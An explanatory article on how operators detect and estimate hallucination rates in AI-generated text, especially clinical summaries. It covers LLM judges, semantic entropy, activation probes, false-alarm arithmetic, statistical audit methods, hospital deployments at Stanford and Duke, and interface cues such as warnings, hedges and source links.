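An AI judge needs instructions but no special training, and it can give a reason for its verdict. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. One test used 2,675 answers, summaries and business descriptions, each with its source. People had found unsupported or contradictory content in 35% of these texts.

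GPT-6 Sol and the cheapest decision model, which the paper calls pplx, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but their error rates differed. Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. At the listed prices, Sol would cost about $4,100 per million texts and pplx about $34. Sol took two seconds per text, and pplx took a third of a second.

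Even the expensive judge costs less than half a cent for short texts like these, so price matters mainly for long sources. At Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, reading a 100,000-token patient record costs 20 cents. Rereading it for each of 37 claims would cost $7.40, so checkers usually fetch the relevant passages first.

The judges' stated confidence helped only a little. Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Passing the decision model's least confident verdicts to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a small fraction of Sol's cost. A majority vote of three decision models did worse than the best one alone.

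These figures may overstate how well the checks would work on a current product. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period wrote the test texts, and newer models may well make subtler errors.

On FaithBench, FaithJudge compared each summary with nine human-marked summaries of the same article. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained a clear, unwanted hallucination (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%).

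### Comparing repeated answers

Some checks need no source at all. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start from the observation that a model which lacks an answer often produces a different one each time. Their method puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread:

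SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the different meanings c, and P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. A second model groups the answers by meaning, testing whether two answers imply each other. An operator without access to the answering model's probabilities can estimate P(c) as the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model is asked three times how severe a patient's stenosis is, and answers "severe", "it is severe" and "moderate". The first two mean the same, so there are two groups, with shares of ⅔ and ⅓:

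SE = −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) ≈ 0.64

Three answers with the same meaning would give 0, and three different ones would give about 1.10. The operator sets the score above which an answer counts as doubtful. The grouping can go wrong. In one case, the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, and their method's AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Generating ten extra answers per question takes a lot of computing for a product with many users. The researchers withheld the source passages because models given the passages made too few errors to study. The result therefore applies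 to answers from memory, and the method may work differently on summaries.

An entropy check cannot detect consistent errors, because if a model misreads a note the same way ten times out of ten, the entropy of its answers is zero.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. For each token, the simplest version calculates

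p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the model's internal activity at that token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation adds almost no computation to generating the text, and it can trigger a warning before the model finishes the sentence.

The training data is the expensive part. To produce it, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name or date in thousands of long answers as supported or not. A person who checked a sample of 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

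The simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. The better probe caught 72% of invented names and dates at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones.

Companies that buy access to a closed model can't read its internal activity, but they could run its text through an open model with a probe, at extra cost. Probes trained on one model's output worked nearly as well on another's. A larger limitation for summaries is that Obeso and colleagues did not train these probes to detect when a text contradicts a supplied source. "Moderate" is not an invented name, so the probes weren't trained to catch the stenosis error. The probes did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, which suggests that they pick up more than invented names, but that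 result doesn't show that they would catch a swapped word in a chart.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

A check's sensitivity is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct claims it passes. Suppose 3% of a product's claims are wrong, and a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, 30 are wrong and 970 are correct. The check flags 24 of the wrong claims and 97 of the correct ones, 121 in all, so only about one in five flags is right.

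In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong, s the sensitivity and t the specificity,

share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

Raising the check's sensitivity would hardly help, since only 24% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every error. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% instead would make 71% of flags correct. A pass is much more informative than a flag, since only 6 of the 879 claims that pass are wrong, or 0.7% compared with 3% before the check.

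The table applies the formula to measured error rates, assuming that 3% of the items were wrong in each case. The comparison is rough because the tests used different texts and different units, from a single claim to a whole summary.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | Items flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 90% | 12% | 20% |
| HallOumi (Agnoli and colleagues) | 91% | 76% | 26% | 11% |
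| FaithJudge (Tamber and colleagues) | 81% | 87% | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Liu and colleagues) | 94% | 71% | 31% | 9% |
| pplx (Liu and colleagues) | 69% | 97% | 5% | 40% |
| Better probe (Obeso and colleagues) | 72% | 90% | 12% | 18% |

HallOumi looked much better in the human check, where 30 of its 46 flags were correct, because a third of the statements checked were unsupported. Most of its flags would be false alarms in a product that seldom erred. As summarising models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags from any check with fixed error rates.

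The percentage of agreement with human reviewers hides this problem. If 3% of claims are wrong, a program that passes every claim will agree with the reviewers 97% of the time.

Scout, a tool built at Duke Health in North Carolina, uses a patient's record to answer questions and attaches a citation to each claim. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues ran a modified VeriFact check, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on Scout's output for 70 test tasks. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and flagged nothing in 47 of the outputs. The team then checked every claim in five outputs by hand. The judge had flagged 17 of the 187 claims, but the record supported 11 of those. The other 170 claims were all correct.

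About a third of the flags were correct, in a sample where 3.2% of the claims were unsupported. The judge's specificity was 94%, and a lower specificity would have reduced that share. Its sensitivity was 100%, but this figure is less certain because there were only six errors to find. A judge that caught 61% of errors would still find all six about one time in twenty. The five outputs also contained a third of all the flags, so they were not typical of the 70.

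In some false alarms, the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others, it marked a fair rewording as inaccurate or flagged the lack of information that the question had not asked for. Two of the six unsupported claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The main faults in the six were outdated information and symptoms placed in the wrong part of a list. Gao and colleagues found no claim that was made up without any related content in the record.

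### What the checks miss

A check that starts from the summary's claims misses omissions, as most of the benchmarks do. A check could instead split the source into claims and test whether the summary contains each one, but a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source. In the mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues studied, only 3.45% of the transcript sentences held relevant information that the note lacked. A reversed check would have to pick these out from the small talk and repetition that the note rightly dropped. Since 3.45% is close to the 3% in the example above, a check with the same sensitivity and specificity would again be wrong in nearly four flags out of five.

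Checking the text against a list of what it should contain avoids some of these problems. The most developed example is the set of physicians' criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied to health overviews, with a median of 12 criteria per overview. In a separate test, the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect). But that test covered only 34 general criteria, while most of the criteria in the health overview audit were specific to one question.

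Writing 12 criteria for every new patient is impractical, but a hospital could write one list for documents with standard content, such as discharge summaries, and reuse it. The list might require current medicines, allergies and follow-up appointments. It would catch a missing medicines section, but probably not the omission of one medicine. At Duke, a fuller analysis of omissions was still future work.

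A checker can also miss errors that come from false or outdated sources, as with the Oxford vaccine trial. In a patient's record, for example, a newer note may rule out a diagnosis made in an older one. A checker that sees only the older, cited note will accept the diagnosis. A separate search of the whole record could turn up the newer note, but it would also give the checker more text to misread.

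The judge can also make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose that 3% of claims are wrong and a judge misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause. Then 0.6% of all claims are errors that the judge misses. If the judge is a similar model and shares the misreading behind half of the errors, it misses all of those and 20% of the rest. The missed errors are then 1.8% of all claims, three times as many. Testing the judge on another model's errors would not reveal this.

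A judge from a different company may help, but the evidence is thin. Tamber and colleagues checked whether judges favour their own output and found little sign of it in one case, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for faithfulness and two judges from other companies ranked it first. Even without favouritism, two models can share a misreading. Liu and colleagues cite work on other grading tasks in which overlapping errors limited the benefit of a second judge. They also found that adding decision models did little for errors of logic, where the other models could not correct the best model's doubtful verdicts.

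### Blocking, flagging and logging

An operator can use a check's verdict to withhold the text, warn the reader, or keep a record for later review. Withholding the text prevents the most harm when the verdict is right, but it also makes false alarms the most disruptive. The five hand-checked Scout outputs averaged 37 claims. If a check had a specificity of 90% and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one claim in 98% of error-free summaries of that length, and blocking every flagged summary would make the product unusable. In practice, flags cluster in fewer summaries, and the same rule would have blocked 23 of the 70 Scout outputs. Most of the flags that staff checked were false alarms, so many of those 23 outputs were probably sound.

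Obeso and colleagues tested blocking on short factual questions by having the system stop and decline to answer as soon as their probe scored any token above a threshold. The answers it still gave were more often right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for ordinary products. Blocking makes more sense for a narrow class of error that a check can detect with few false alarms, such as a drug dose that differs from the one in the record. The operator can also have the model rewrite a flagged sentence and check the new version, though a false alarm may then turn a correct sentence into a wrong one.

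Flagging leaves the decision to the reader, who can open the source. In the worked example, a reader of a 37-claim summary would see four or five flags, of which about one would be correct. Someone who checks the first few and finds nothing wrong may well ignore the rest, as people do with other alarms that are usually false. A check with few false alarms, like pplx, therefore suits this use better than one that catches nearly everything, like Sol. Its drawback is that readers may take the absence of a flag as approval, when almost a third of the errors have none. (How to display such warnings is a question of interface design.)

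Logging doesn't protect the person reading the text, but false alarms do the least harm with this method because they take up only the reviewers' time. A team can start with the flagged outputs, where errors are several times as common as elsewhere. In the example, about one in five flagged claims would contain an error, compared with one in 33 claims picked at random.

Logs can also show that something has changed, but the signal is fairly weak. If the share of wrong claims doubled from 3% to 6%, the share of claims flagged would rise only from 12.1% to 14.2%, because most flags are false alarms. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that size among 500 claims, but would be very unlikely to among 10,000. A rise might also come from a change in the documents or in the judge, so someone has to read a sample before blaming the model. Estimating the error rate from the flag rate also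 requires a sample that people have checked.

Duke uses its judge in roughly this way. Clinicians manually review the output for each new use of Scout, and the cases they mark go into a reference set. The judge then runs periodically, and whenever the team changes the model or its instructions, to check for signs that quality has dropped.

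## Estimating the true error rate from samples

An operator can estimate a system's error rate by having people check a random sample of its outputs. If about 3% of claims are wrong, checking about 1,100 is enough to estimate the rate to within a percentage point, whether the system makes fifty thousand claims a month or fifty million. An automatic check can halve this work or increase it several times over, depending on how the operator uses it.

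### What to log

To confirm the stenosis error, a reviewer needs only the summary and the cardiology note. To find out how it happened, the reviewer also needs a record of:

- the request, including settings such as the date range
- the passages that the search retrieved, as they read at the time
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the search software
- the output as the doctor saw it
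- what the doctor did with it, including any edits.

Reviewers need the retrieved passages to tell whether the search missed the cardiology note or the model misread it, and the versions to tell whether a recent update caused the mistake. The edits show whether the doctor caught it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the records that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, kept of its tool AI Consult. The tool gives clinicians red, yellow or green feedback on their decisions. Managers could see the input, the rating and the final patient notes for more than 8,000 calls to the model a day, so they could count how often a clinician left a red rating unresolved. They could not tell from the count whether the clinician had missed the alert, ignored it or disagreed with it.

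Such logs are also a privacy risk. Pinterest keeps the samples it uses to measure harmful content in access-controlled tables with time limits, and labels the content without using people's identities. A hospital can't separate content from identity as easily, because the content is the patient's record. It could store pointers to the notes instead of copying them, and delete most logs after a few months while keeping a random sample for longer. Staff then couldn't trace an error found after its log was deleted.

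### A random audit

The number of claims that people must check is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence interval. For an error rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, the sample needs about 1,120 claims. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or about 4,470.

The formula needs a rough guess at the error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds for any error rate. The paper describes the bound as conservative, and it requires about 18,400 claims for the same margin. An operator who has run a small pilot can use the pilot's error rate as the guess and doesn't need the bound.

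A more common problem is that claims from the same summary are not independent. Suppose each summary makes 37 claims and errors cluster slightly, with a correlation of 0.05 between claims in the same summary. If reviewers check 30 whole summaries, they cover about 1,120 claims, but the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points instead of the one point it would be if the claims were independent. Taking one claim from each of 1,120 summaries avoids this, but reviewers then have to open 1,120 charts.

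Sometimes the reviewers find no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean items, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean items put the limit at 2%.

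### Correcting an imperfect check

Checking a thousand claims by hand is slow, so an operator may prefer to run an automatic check on everything and correct for its mistakes. The check flags some of the wrong claims and, by mistake, some of the correct ones:

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

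Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. In the earlier example, a check with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 12.1% of claims. The formula gives 0.021 / 0.7, or 3%, which is the true error rate.

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on the specificity:

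| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0.1% |
| 89% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 91% | 4.4% |
| 92% | 5.7% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated error rate by about half, and a specificity of 87% would make the estimate negative. Because most flags are false alarms, a small change in the false-alarm rate can look like a large change in the number of errors. Sensitivity matters much less. The estimate is 3.5% with a sensitivity of 70% and 2.6% with a sensitivity of 90%.

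To measure a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 3,460 correct claims, which is three times the size of the random audit. Even then, the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4.4%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one that uses the same human labels to check outputs directly. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true error rate is 3%, both must be above about 97%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, was good enough to beat a human-only audit. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one judge was.

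Choi and colleagues got a similar result when they had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any human labels on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge can easily reach high accuracy when most answers are right, as GPT-5.5's were.

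A judge's error rates can also change when the model it judges changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by one small model and 0.09 on answers by another. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result that the worse model was better. A hospital that replaces its summarising model therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again on the new model's summaries.

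### Combining a check with a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use an automatic check without first measuring its sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample, and the operator compares their verdicts with those of the automatic check on the same items. The average difference then serves as a correction for everything else:

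estimate = check's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − check's rate) on the sample

The audit of Google's health overviews has the data needed for this method. HallOumi accepted 47.1% of about 12,000 cited statements. In the sample of 100 that people also judged, it accepted 54 and the human coders accepted 67, so it was 13 points too strict. Adding that difference to 47.1% gives about 60%. Agnoli and colleagues used the correction formula instead.

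| Method | Statements supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 67% | 58% to 76% |
| Correction formula | 57% | 45% to 69% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 52% to 68% |

The correction formula gives the widest interval, even wider than the one from ignoring HallOumi. Prediction-powered inference gives the narrowest, but it assumes that the 100 statements were a random sample of the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of correct answers in the hand-checked sample differs from the share in the rest, while the correction formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are unchanged. HallOumi accepted a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which could be due to chance. If the sample was unusually easy, 57% is the better estimate.

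A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the automatic check gets, so that a poor check does little harm. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the check's scores and people's. They derived the rule for comparisons between translation systems, but it also works for a single error rate. HallOumi would save about 40%. Most of the flags from the check in the 3% example are false alarms, so it would save only about 13%, reducing the audit from 1,120 claims to 970.

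### Checking risky outputs more often

An automatic check is more useful for choosing what people should look at. In the 3% example, the flagged claims make up 12.1% of the total but contain 80% of the errors. Suppose that reviewers check 224 flagged claims and find 44 errors, then check 335 unflagged claims and find two. The raw error rate in this sample is 8.2%, which is far too high because flagged claims are over-represented. Weighting each group by its real share of the output corrects for this:

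0.121 × 44/224 + 0.879 × 2/335 = 0.029

The estimate is 2.9%, plus or minus about one percentage point, and required only 559 checks. The table compares the methods for this example. The figure for the correction formula comes from Choi and colleagues' equations. It is a best case because it assumes that reviewers already have the ideal mix of wrong and correct claims for testing the automatic check.

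| Method | Claims people must check for a margin of one point |
|---|---|
| Checking flagged claims more often | 560 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 970 |
| Simple random audit | 1,120 |
| Correction formula | 7,200 |

The weighted estimate depends heavily on the two errors among unflagged claims. One more error there would raise the estimate by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for one more among flagged claims. Reviewers should therefore take particular care with unflagged claims. A team that checked only flagged claims could not estimate the overall error rate.

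*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. The study deliberately drew many high-risk passages from a set of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Major errors appeared in 6.9% of the sample, but the estimate for the full set was 2.9%. (A panel of language models judged the translations, so both figures include the panel's own mistakes.)

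Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score. With the risk score, the samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as with views alone. Pinterest's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. A search company could also count views instead of items, so that a wrong overview seen by a million people would count for more than one seen by ten.

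Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval nearly three times as wide, because an occasional low-scoring violation then received an enormous weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) similarly warns about poor uncertainty scores.

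A model's stated confidence can be an easily obtained risk score even if it is exaggerated, because it is used only to sort outputs into groups. Choi and colleagues tried this with 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5. When they divided the checks among the groups according to size, the estimate's typical error was 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. Dividing the checks equally gave a typical error of 4.6 points because many went to groups with few answers.

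### Detecting a change

An audit estimates the error rate only for the period it covers. The rate may change later because of a new model, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users' requests, the search system and the connected tools can change too. Operators can watch for changes in the error rate with control charts, which factories have long used to notice when a machine starts making more defective parts.

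Suppose a team checks 300 random claims a week and normally finds nine errors, or 3%. Chance typically moves the count by about three. A Shewhart chart, the simplest kind of control chart, might raise an alarm at 18 errors, which is three times the usual variation above the average. It would raise a false alarm about once in four years. It would raise an alarm in about half of all weeks if the error rate doubled, but in only about one week in seven if the rate rose to 4.5%.

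A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart is better at finding small rises that last. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Each week, the team updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + errors found − normal number − K)

K is an allowance for ordinary variation. If nine errors a week is normal, K is 1.5 and the alarm level is 12, then four weeks with 13, 15, 12 and 14 errors give running totals of 2.5, 7, 8.5 and 12. The chart raises an alarm in the fourth week, although no single week came close to 18 errors. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

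If the team knows when an update happened, it can compare the error rates before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4.5%, it would need about 2,500 randomly sampled claims from each period. Running both versions on the same fixed set of test cases usually requires far fewer claims, because differences between the documents no longer add noise. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model, the instructions, the search ranking or the document collection changes. The set should include past failures.

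Operators don't always know about updates, because companies can change a hosted model without changing its version name (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). It therefore makes sense to rerun the test set on a schedule as well as after known updates. Tests in the same paper suggest that cases aimed at specific risks can reveal a decline that doesn't show in the overall score. A fixed test set can't replace the random audit, though, because it doesn't change when users start asking for something new.

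The judge's labeling may also cause a false alarm. When Pinterest's figures jump, the company relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before it accepts that anything has changed.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine in California built for its own staff, shows how much of this a hospital can do. Clinicians can use it inside the patient record to ask questions or request a summary. Seven automations also run fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chat tool opened to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025 and had 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in its first three months.

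The hospital monitors system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity is whether the software works, measured by response times (mostly under 20 seconds), errors and timeouts. Staff also periodically re-extract some patients' data to check whether the records reaching the model have changed. Performance is whether the outputs are right, and impact is what people do with them.

For each automation, the team keeps a reference set of patients, with the records and instructions used and the answers clinicians settled on. The team reruns the set whenever a model is updated or withdrawn, and adds cases from clinicians' feedback in daily work. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions. Of the patients they confirmed, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice. The 81% covers only patients the automation picked out, so it does not reflect any suitable patients the automation missed.

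No reference set could cover the chat tool, because users can ask it anything. The team sorted the logged requests by task and found that about 30% were for summaries. Its 10% sample of the sessions between September 9 and December 1 contained 719 summaries. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each piece of a summary with up to 200 of the most similar passages in the patient's record.

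The judge found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Shah and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if nothing in the record supports it and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it. About half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim of either kind. In a pilot that July, 447 summaries had averaged 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies. The fall in inaccuracies may well be due to chance, and the pilot's volunteers may have asked for different things. Staff who read through errors from the pilot found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrong guesses about the care plan.

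The judge is a larger source of uncertainty than the sample size. Shah and colleagues give no sensitivity or specificity for it, so nobody can correct the total of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Duke's check came from the same original method, and 11 of the 17 flags that Duke's staff reviewed were false alarms. If the same share of Stanford's flags were false, the true figure would be about 0.8. This is a rough guess because the staff reviewed only five outputs. Stanford could get a much better estimate by having clinicians check about 100 flagged claims, plus a sample of unflagged ones to see what the judge misses. The 2.33 figure also leaves out omissions.

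Only about 5% of users, or around 50 people, gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and two thirds of the ratings were positive. Among the five most common tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. The team could see from these differences where to look for problems, and users who pressed thumbs-down could describe the error. Too few people responded for the team to estimate from the ratings how often summaries were wrong.

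Shah and colleagues also suggest recording how often users open the source documents, because people may check less as they get used to the tool.

### What an outside auditor can do

Auditors can use most of these methods on a public product without seeing its logs. They can send it their own questions, check a random sample of the answers by hand, and combine the results with those of an automatic check, as Agnoli and colleagues did with Google's overviews. They can also repeat questions to look for changes in the answers, as Full Fact did every day for ten weeks.

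When auditors choose the questions, the error rate they measure applies only to those questions. Without logs, they don't know what people ask or how many see each answer, so they can't weight the errors by views as Pinterest does. They can read the pages an answer cites, but not the passages the search passed to the model, which makes it hard to tell a search error from a writing error. They also can't see which version of the model wrote an answer, or whether a user corrected it.

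An outside auditor can't obtain the outputs of a hospital's tool unless the hospital cooperates. The hospital could supply a random sample of summaries and source notes with patients' names removed. The auditor should choose which sessions to include, for example by using random numbers to pick them from the full list, because a sample picked by the hospital might leave out the worst days.

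## Interface designs that help readers notice errors

An audit can show that 3% of the claims in a hospital's AI summaries are wrong, but a doctor reading one summary still has to work out which claims, if any, are wrong. The design of the interface may help. Some designs only remind readers that AI makes mistakes, while others point to an answer, a passage or a type of content that is likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use fallible AI output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider more targeted cues promising but say the evidence is limited.

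A good design makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject many more right ones. A notice telling readers to ignore the tool would meet only the first requirement. Both effects are easiest to measure on questions with a single right answer, so most of the experiments used those, and only one of the 18 studies had people summarise articles.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the kind of warning chatbots often display. They gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and half the students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

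The title overstates this result. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it much. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a switch or more than doubled them.

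*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested whether a reminder to verify AI advice helps people judge when to follow it. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder that the AI might not know the full context and that its advice should be verified. When participants and the advice disagreed on an LSAT question, people who saw the reminder resisted 56% of the bad advice, compared with 44% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the good advice (71% against 66%).

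The reminder was the only one of the three designs that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, which fits poorly with the ranking by Blanchard and colleagues. But the evidence is weak. Each participant answered only two LSAT questions, and the improvement in balance had a p-value of 0.04. The table has 36 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two results that strong. The balance did not clearly improve on the bean task. Each participant also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues think regular users may learn to ignore it.

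In another experiment in the review, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Companies may still like disclaimers because they are cheap and might limit liability, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclaimers offer much legal protection. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

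### Hedged wording

A system can express doubt about a particular answer. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives examples such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people answering trivia questions chose between relying on a model's answer and looking it up themselves. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's".

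The experiment behind Microsoft's advice tested people on yes-or-no medical questions, using an AI search tool whose answers were wrong half of the time. People got 64% of the questions right when none of the answers contained hedges, and 73% when some began with a first-person hedge. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People without AI got 74% right, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm caused by this unusually inaccurate tool.

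In the group that saw first-person hedges, people answered correctly 52% of the time when the AI's wrong answer carried a hedge and 44% of the time when it didn't. When the AI's answer was correct, they were right slightly less often with a hedge (89%) than without one (92%).

Hedges help most when they appear mainly on wrong answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still hard to compute a language model's uncertainty reliably. In medical summaries, hedges can also be ambiguous, because doctors hedge too. If a summary says that a patient "may have" moderate stenosis, the reader can't tell whether the cardiologist or the model was unsure. A separate mark beside the sentence for the model's uncertainty would avoid this confusion.

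### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and source links separately. The 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of its answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The table gives the share of questions that participants got right.

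| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta was wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, while links helped in both cases. Explanations had even worse results in a trial with 111 medical students (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

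Links without an explanation gave the best protection against wrong answers, but that doesn't make them the best design for every product. If Theta is right on a share q of the questions, the two designs with links give

accuracy with links only = 0.73q + 0.32(1 − q)

accuracy with both = 0.80q + 0.23(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.57. A product that is right 95% of the time would do better with both, with accuracy of about 77% rather than 71%, because people would follow more of its right answers. The decision is easier for an operator who already shows explanations, because adding links improved accuracy a little when the answer was right and more when it was wrong. A summary is close to this case, because it is nearly all supporting detail and has no short answer that could be shown alone.

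The links helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened one also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may have helped less than the difference in accuracy suggests. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas the citations in search overviews often don't support the text.

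Professionals can review an AI's sources and still follow its bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered cases alone, then with a language model, and rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. With the model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

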